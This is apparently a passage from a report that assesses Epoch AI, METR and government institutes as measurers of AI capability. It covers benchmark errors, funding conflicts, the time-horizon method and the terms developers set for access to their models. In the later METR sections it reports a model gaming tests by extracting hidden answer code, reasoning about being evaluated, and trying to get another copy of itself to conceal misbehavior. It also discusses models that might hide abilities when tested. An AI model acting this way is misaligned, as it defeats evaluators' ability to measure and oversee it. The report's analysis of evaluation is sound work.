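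Epoch then changed its rules. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start, and to disclose both publicly when it releases a benchmark. It also promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer every AI company access on equal terms. It did neither for Tier 4, the harder set of problems that OpenAI commissioned next, and OpenAI was again the only company with access. But Epoch withheld 20 of Tier 4's 50 problems as a private check, a larger share than the 50 of 300 it withheld from the original set.

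### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure was 42% once people had finished checking. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 on June 12, leaving 338.

Errors in the answer key probably distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did. Special access could have helped only one company's models, whereas a wrong answer in the key penalizes every model that solves the problem correctly. Scores from before June 2026 are therefore unreliable measures of what models could do at the time, and a trend that joins them to later scores would be unreliable too.

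The episode also shows a drawback of keeping a test secret. Outsiders could correct Our World in Data's vaccination figures because the sources were public. Only 12 of the 338 FrontierMath problems are public, so almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could have noticed the errors. Epoch deserves credit for announcing the problem before it had a fix, publishing the number of errors and keeping the old version available. It lists the audit among its 2026 engagements with OpenAI but does not explain what OpenAI did. OpenAI, which owned most of the problems and whose models Epoch scores on them, therefore had some involvement in correcting them.

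### Who pays Epoch

Most of Epoch's money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grants listed on Epoch AI's *Funders* page total about $47.8 million since 2022, including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 that is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the total value of the listed donations with stated amounts. The others include $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risks of AI, and smaller sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

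Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's results. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs its AI governance grants, told Epoch that the funder's strategy depends heavily on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and that it often takes numbers on that question from Epoch's reports. This reliance gives Coefficient Giving a reason to want accurate estimates. But an organization that gets nearly all its donations from one funder will find it hard to ignore that funder's view of which questions are urgent when it chooses what to study.

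Epoch also does paid work for the companies it measures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned evaluations or benchmarks, and Anthropic paid for a small pilot in 2024. Google DeepMind also commissioned a 2025 report on whether AI could keep growing at its current pace until 2030, which concluded that the likely obstacles could be overcome. Other clients include the British government, the EU's AI Office and two investment firms, Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch requires full editorial independence in anything it publishes from this work.

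The page does not give the amounts that clients paid and may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, but a rough calculation suggests that the sums are small. Epoch raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and the donations it lists for that year come to nearly $10 million. That leaves about $350,000 for everything else, including 13 commissioned projects, although some payments may fall in other years. If the sums are this small, Epoch could probably manage without any one company as a client, but losing Coefficient Giving would be a crisis.

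Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It reasons that gains on them would give it more money if AI advances quickly, when its work would matter most. This makes sense as insurance, but Epoch then profits if investors become more optimistic about AI, and it publishes research that investors read and sometimes buy. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio whose size the page does not give. Nothing suggests that they have affected an estimate, but the Federation of American Scientists would find it much harder to answer critics if it owned shares in missile manufacturers.

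Epoch has had its own board since early 2025, when it separated from the organization that had managed its legal and financial affairs. No government or company appoints the board's members. A regulator or AI company that disliked a figure could not call anyone with the authority over Epoch's staff that Jim Yong Kim's aides had over staff at the World Bank.

### A provider that won't recommend policies

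Epoch does not make policy recommendations or lobby, and it describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. Its staff hold a range of opinions and may express them personally. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which studies the danger of AI systems that scheme against their users. Besiroglu, another co-founder, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to automate human work.

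People with different aims appear to accept Epoch's figures. The AI Futures Project, which warns about the loss of control over AI, uses Epoch's index of model capabilities in its forecasts. A fellow at the Institute for Progress, which campaigns for faster scientific and technological progress, told Epoch that it was probably the organization he cited most. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that Epoch was "highly trusted by all camps" in Washington. Epoch chose to publish these testimonials from its own survey, so they do not show how many people distrust it. Most of the people quoted work on AI policy and research, and legislators who want no regulation at all might trust Epoch less.

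Epoch does campaign on one subject, the reporting of compute. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* describes an opinion piece in which Epoch asked researchers to publish the compute they use, partly because this would provide "a tangible lever" for regulation. The request was addressed to researchers rather than governments, and better reporting would improve Epoch's own data. The Federation does something similar when it petitions the American government to declassify information about its nuclear stockpile.

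The Federation goes much further and openly argues for smaller arsenals. A reader who rejects its politics can still trust its count of the American arsenal, because that count has been close to official totals. Epoch has no comparable record for the closed models that matter most to regulators. If it began recommending a threshold, its opponents could suspect that its estimates were biased toward the recommendation, and it would have few confirmed figures to rebut them.

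## METR, government institutes and the testing of AI models

Epoch can roughly estimate a closed model's training compute without its developer's help, but finding out what a model can do requires running it. METR runs the models, and its chart of time horizons is probably the best-known chart in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the University of California statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), credits the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose supporters include Yoshua Bengio and the American senator Bernie Sanders.

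### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer could mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, the model picks out the shell script from four file names. In one of the longest, which takes a person about eight hours, the model speeds up a program for testing stock trades by writing code for graphics chips.

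Skilled people made timed attempts at most of the tasks, with more than 800 attempts taking 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length would be two hours (√(1 × 4)). On tasks of a minute or longer, people failed in 272 of 558 attempts, and the calculation leaves those out. If the slower people fail a task, its recorded length will therefore be too short. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

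Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands on a computer. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is simplest in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

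In late 2025 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 ÷ 27)^β = 4 and β is about 0.58. The curve then gives these chances of success for other task lengths.

| Task length | Predicted chance of success |
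|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The 80% horizon is less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the ratio was usually between a sixth and a quarter for earlier models. The headline figure, the 50% horizon, is therefore of little use to someone who needs a job done right four times out of five.

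A five-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, and not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed had no prior knowledge of the projects, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

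A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. The team trusts this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that suit AI, every horizon would come out too long, but the growth rate would hardly change.

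### New tasks and a corrected formula

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with a larger one of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of those 31, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes under the new suite, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The models were the same, so most of the change came from the tasks. The new estimates shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones but considers the new suite better overall.

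SIPRI can recalculate an old series when it changes its method, but METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed different software. The long-run trend therefore combines old estimates for the earliest models with new ones for the rest.

In March METR (2026) reported that its fitting program had mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened 80% horizons generally. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake probably accounts for some of the tenfold gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons.

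After the correction, Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR also published what the figure would have been under other choices.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the tasks that METR has made public | 7 h 11 min |
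| Leave out the public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the model in the second row gets a lower score for doing better. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there produce a shallower curve, which reaches 50% success at a longer task length. The adjustment for errors is itself very uncertain, but it is clearly needed, because METR found that a fifth of its estimated task lengths were off by more than a factor of four.

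All these figures fall within METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of formula. One of the original paper's main authors had already complained in January that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

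Outsiders can check part of this work, because METR publishes its analysis code and the record of which attempts succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian used that record to test METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. They found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Only about 15% of the tasks are public, so outsiders can redo METR's calculations but not most of its tests.

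### When the models outgrow the tasks

METR needs some tasks that a model fails, or it cannot tell where the model's success rate crosses 50%. A month after METR introduced the larger suite, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as 16 hours or more and reports that only five of the 228 tasks take that long.

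The next problem was cheating. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
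|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

Suppose a model attempts a task six times, solves it honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts cheating as failure, 67% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating and 83% if METR counts cheating as success.

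Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting it as success assumes that finding a fault in a test is as good as doing the work, which is not true for an employer who needs working software. Discarding the attempts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest ones, but several of the longest tasks had no honest attempts for comparison. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, shows how little the remaining data could rule out. All three calculations also depend on METR having caught the cheating.

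METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, citing benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That may be a sensible way to decide whether a model is dangerous, but it is a poor basis for extending the chart, because a result interpreted using the trend cannot also be used to test it.

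In November Kinniment and colleagues published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Both his article and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original paper's figure was seven months, so readers of either article would think that growth had sped up much less than METR's figures suggest.

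The models did worse on the new tests that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI agents do less well in records of real work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A model with a horizon of a working week should manage more than half of METR's eight-hour tasks. Naam's criticism of the chart is based on such gaps. METR would probably reply that it never claimed to measure messy work in a familiar project, and its documentation supports that. Both can be right, because the chart's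 readers often want to know about that kind of work. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, so they are not a neutral standard for judging METR's.

### Permission to test

Russia and the United States each had a legal right to inspect the other's nuclear bases under the New START treaty. METR has no such right to test AI models, and each developer sets its own terms for access.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the year before, it signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. METR said that the review was understood to cover only confidential information and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

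Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5 were also restrictive. METR had ten business days to test the model through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final version (METR, 2026). METR had much more access in a trial covering four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| Assessment, 2026 | What METR could use | What the developer could do |
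|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Redact, though METR reported almost no redactions that mattered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approve the post before publication |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model, for ten business days | Review and edit the summary |
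| Acceleration at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data, scores of unreleased models and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information |

With its deeper access, METR reached findings that outsiders could not have. Anthropic had earlier estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure on the same kind of index was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), higher because METR could include unreleased models. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

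In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated the speedup of their own work at up to 12 times. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

Anthropic's right to redact then kept most of the best evidence from the public. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) tried to make such cases easier to judge by assessing how much the company had removed, whether its reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. These are useful questions, but readers have to rely on METR's answers because they cannot see the material themselves.

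A legal right to inspect has two advantages over an invitation. First, refusing an inspection breaks a treaty, so other governments notice, as they did when Russia suspended its participation. A developer that does not invite METR breaks no rule and may attract no attention. Second, treaty inspectors work for the rival government, which has a strong reason to be thorough, whereas METR needs the companies to invite it back. This gives METR an incentive to soften its findings, though there is no evidence that it has done so, and its Anthropic report embarrassed a company that was about to sell shares.

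The difference is smaller for models on sale. METR can test those as an ordinary customer, and it publishes a time horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it trusts. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model. The European Union's AI Act also lets the AI Office demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation. Permission matters most for unreleased models, which are usually the most capable and the ones officials know least about.

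### Free computing from the companies it tests

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. However, the companies give it free access to models and free tokens, which they normally charge for. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

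OpenAI calculated that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October 2026 at list prices. An evaluator that used agents at a similar rate would face large bills if a company stopped giving it free tokens. METR needs a lot of tokens to test models, and buying them would send donors' money to the companies. If a fund paid every evaluator's bills from a levy on all developers, no single company could withdraw the money, and donors would not have to pay for the tokens.

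### Models that change between tests

METR needs at least one or two weeks to run a time-horizon evaluation. Its staff connect the model to the test software, adjust the setup on a few practice tasks, run about a thousand attempts and review suspicious ones by hand. By May 2026, METR had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the best models. Opus 4.6 doubled the score of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. After a year, a test result may describe a model that few people use, whereas an estimate of a country's warheads is still useful.

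Developers can also train models toward a test they know. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the leading models of 2025 were in the range of one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks, and that the subject of every task was public. A company that trained on similar material could, even by accident, raise its score without making the model better at other work. Passing two more of the 14 tasks would raise the model's success rate in that range by about 14 percentage points.

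Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard this is to settle. Its time horizon was 40% shorter without the public tasks, mainly because it did very well on a few public machine-learning problems, including one where it always succeeded and Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is good at that type of problem, which may be right, since it also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. But outsiders cannot check what Anthropic says about its training data. When governments gamed the Doing Business ranking by passing laws that earned points before they helped any firm, outsiders could at least read the laws.

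### Models that recognize a test

A bigger difference from the earlier providers' work is that AI models may react to being measured. Governments hide warheads, but the warheads themselves don't respond to inspection. AI models can show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognize a test and may behave differently because of it. A model could hide dangerous abilities, or follow rules during a test that it would break in ordinary use.

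OpenAI let METR read the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, the text the model writes while working through a problem. In its report on the model, METR said it observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior.

This does not prove that Sol behaved differently because it recognized the tests. METR found it reassuring that Sol broke the rules fairly openly, because a company that catches obvious cheating would probably also catch more serious misconduct. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because it could not tell from the test results alone whether they were safer or had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that settling the question requires "deep access to internal systems", which again depends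 on the developer.

The chain of thought helps testers only while it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. OpenAI says it does not train its models to make this text look better, because that might teach them to conceal their intentions. METR credits this policy with making the misbehavior easier to find. If another developer did train its models this way, a tester reading their reasoning might see no sign of misbehavior and wrongly conclude that there was none.

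### Testing by governments

Britain and the United States set up testing institutes after the AI safety summit of November 2023. The British AI Security Institute is part of the technology department, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement.

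The institutes are state-funded, so they need no money from the AI industry or from donors with views about AI. They can also draw on government experts in weapons and cybersecurity, whose knowledge is often secret. But like METR, both institutes began without the legal power to demand access to a model.

Ministers can also change what the institutes are for. Both had "safety" in their names until 2025, when their governments dropped the word and put more emphasis on national security and, in the American case, on competitiveness. Neither institute has anything like SIPRI's mostly foreign board, which separates its researchers from Swedish ministers.

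A government is also a party to the disputes its figures might inform. In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported that its models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the result to warn against relying on foreign AI. The evaluation may well have been accurate, and others could repeat the tests because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. But neither Chinese officials nor Americans are likely to accept a rival government's verdict on their own industry.

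The British institute's most widely accepted contribution may be Inspect, its free software for running AI evaluations. METR switched to it in January 2026, after running the same tasks on both Inspect and its old system. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on the old system and 270 on Inspect, well within the margin of error, but GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. Shared software makes it easier to compare different testers' results, and anyone can examine the code, including people who distrust the British government.

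### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, people from outside organizations who would work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through its training, instead of having ten days to test it at the end.

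METR's report on Anthropic is the most substantial outside examination published since then, but it did not result from the pledge. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the work was separate and had begun well before the pledge, although he called it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. In his statement, he did not say who the embedded evaluators would be or when they would start. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, which would let readers compare it with METR's.

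A pledge of access can leave out the right to publish results in full. METR described its access to Anthropic's data as unprecedented, but Anthropic could still redact the results. An embedded evaluator under the same terms would know more than METR did, but the public might learn no more than it did in November. The value of the pledges therefore depends on whether evaluators can publish without the company's approval, who chooses and pays them, and whether a company can dismiss one whose findings it dislikes. The pledges are also voluntary, and the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, so a company that abandoned its pledge would risk embarrassment but probably no penalty.

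### Whether more testers would help

Supporters of testing can reply that no single evaluation has to be perfect. METR, Epoch, Artificial Analysis and the government institutes all test models, and each new model gives them another chance to find mistakes. If several organizations with different tasks and funders found the same trend, the faults of any one test would matter much less.

This reply is strong where the testers' tests have different weaknesses. A developer can train toward one public set of tasks, but would struggle to train toward five private ones without making the model better in general. An error in one answer key, like those in FrontierMath, would stand out if models did well on every other mathematics test. Different methods also help. Epoch's index of model capabilities combines many benchmarks and does not use human time, so errors in METR's task lengths cannot affect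 it.

Repeated tests also make trends more reliable than single results. The time horizon of Opus 4.6 might have been five hours or 66, but even an error that large would matter little to a trend that runs from two seconds to a working week. Nguyen and Fithian changed METR's formula and still found the same broad pattern of growth. Policymakers can therefore use the trend to judge fairly reliably whether AI is improving quickly, but not whether a particular model is safe to release.

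Adding testers does much less to solve problems that all the testers share. Six of the eight global temperature records use largely the same thermometers, and several AI testers may use the same software, public tasks or access agreement with a developer. If a company does not let anyone see its best unreleased model, five organizations will know no more about it than one would. A model that recognizes tests may recognize all of them, in which case several clean results would be no more reassuring than one.
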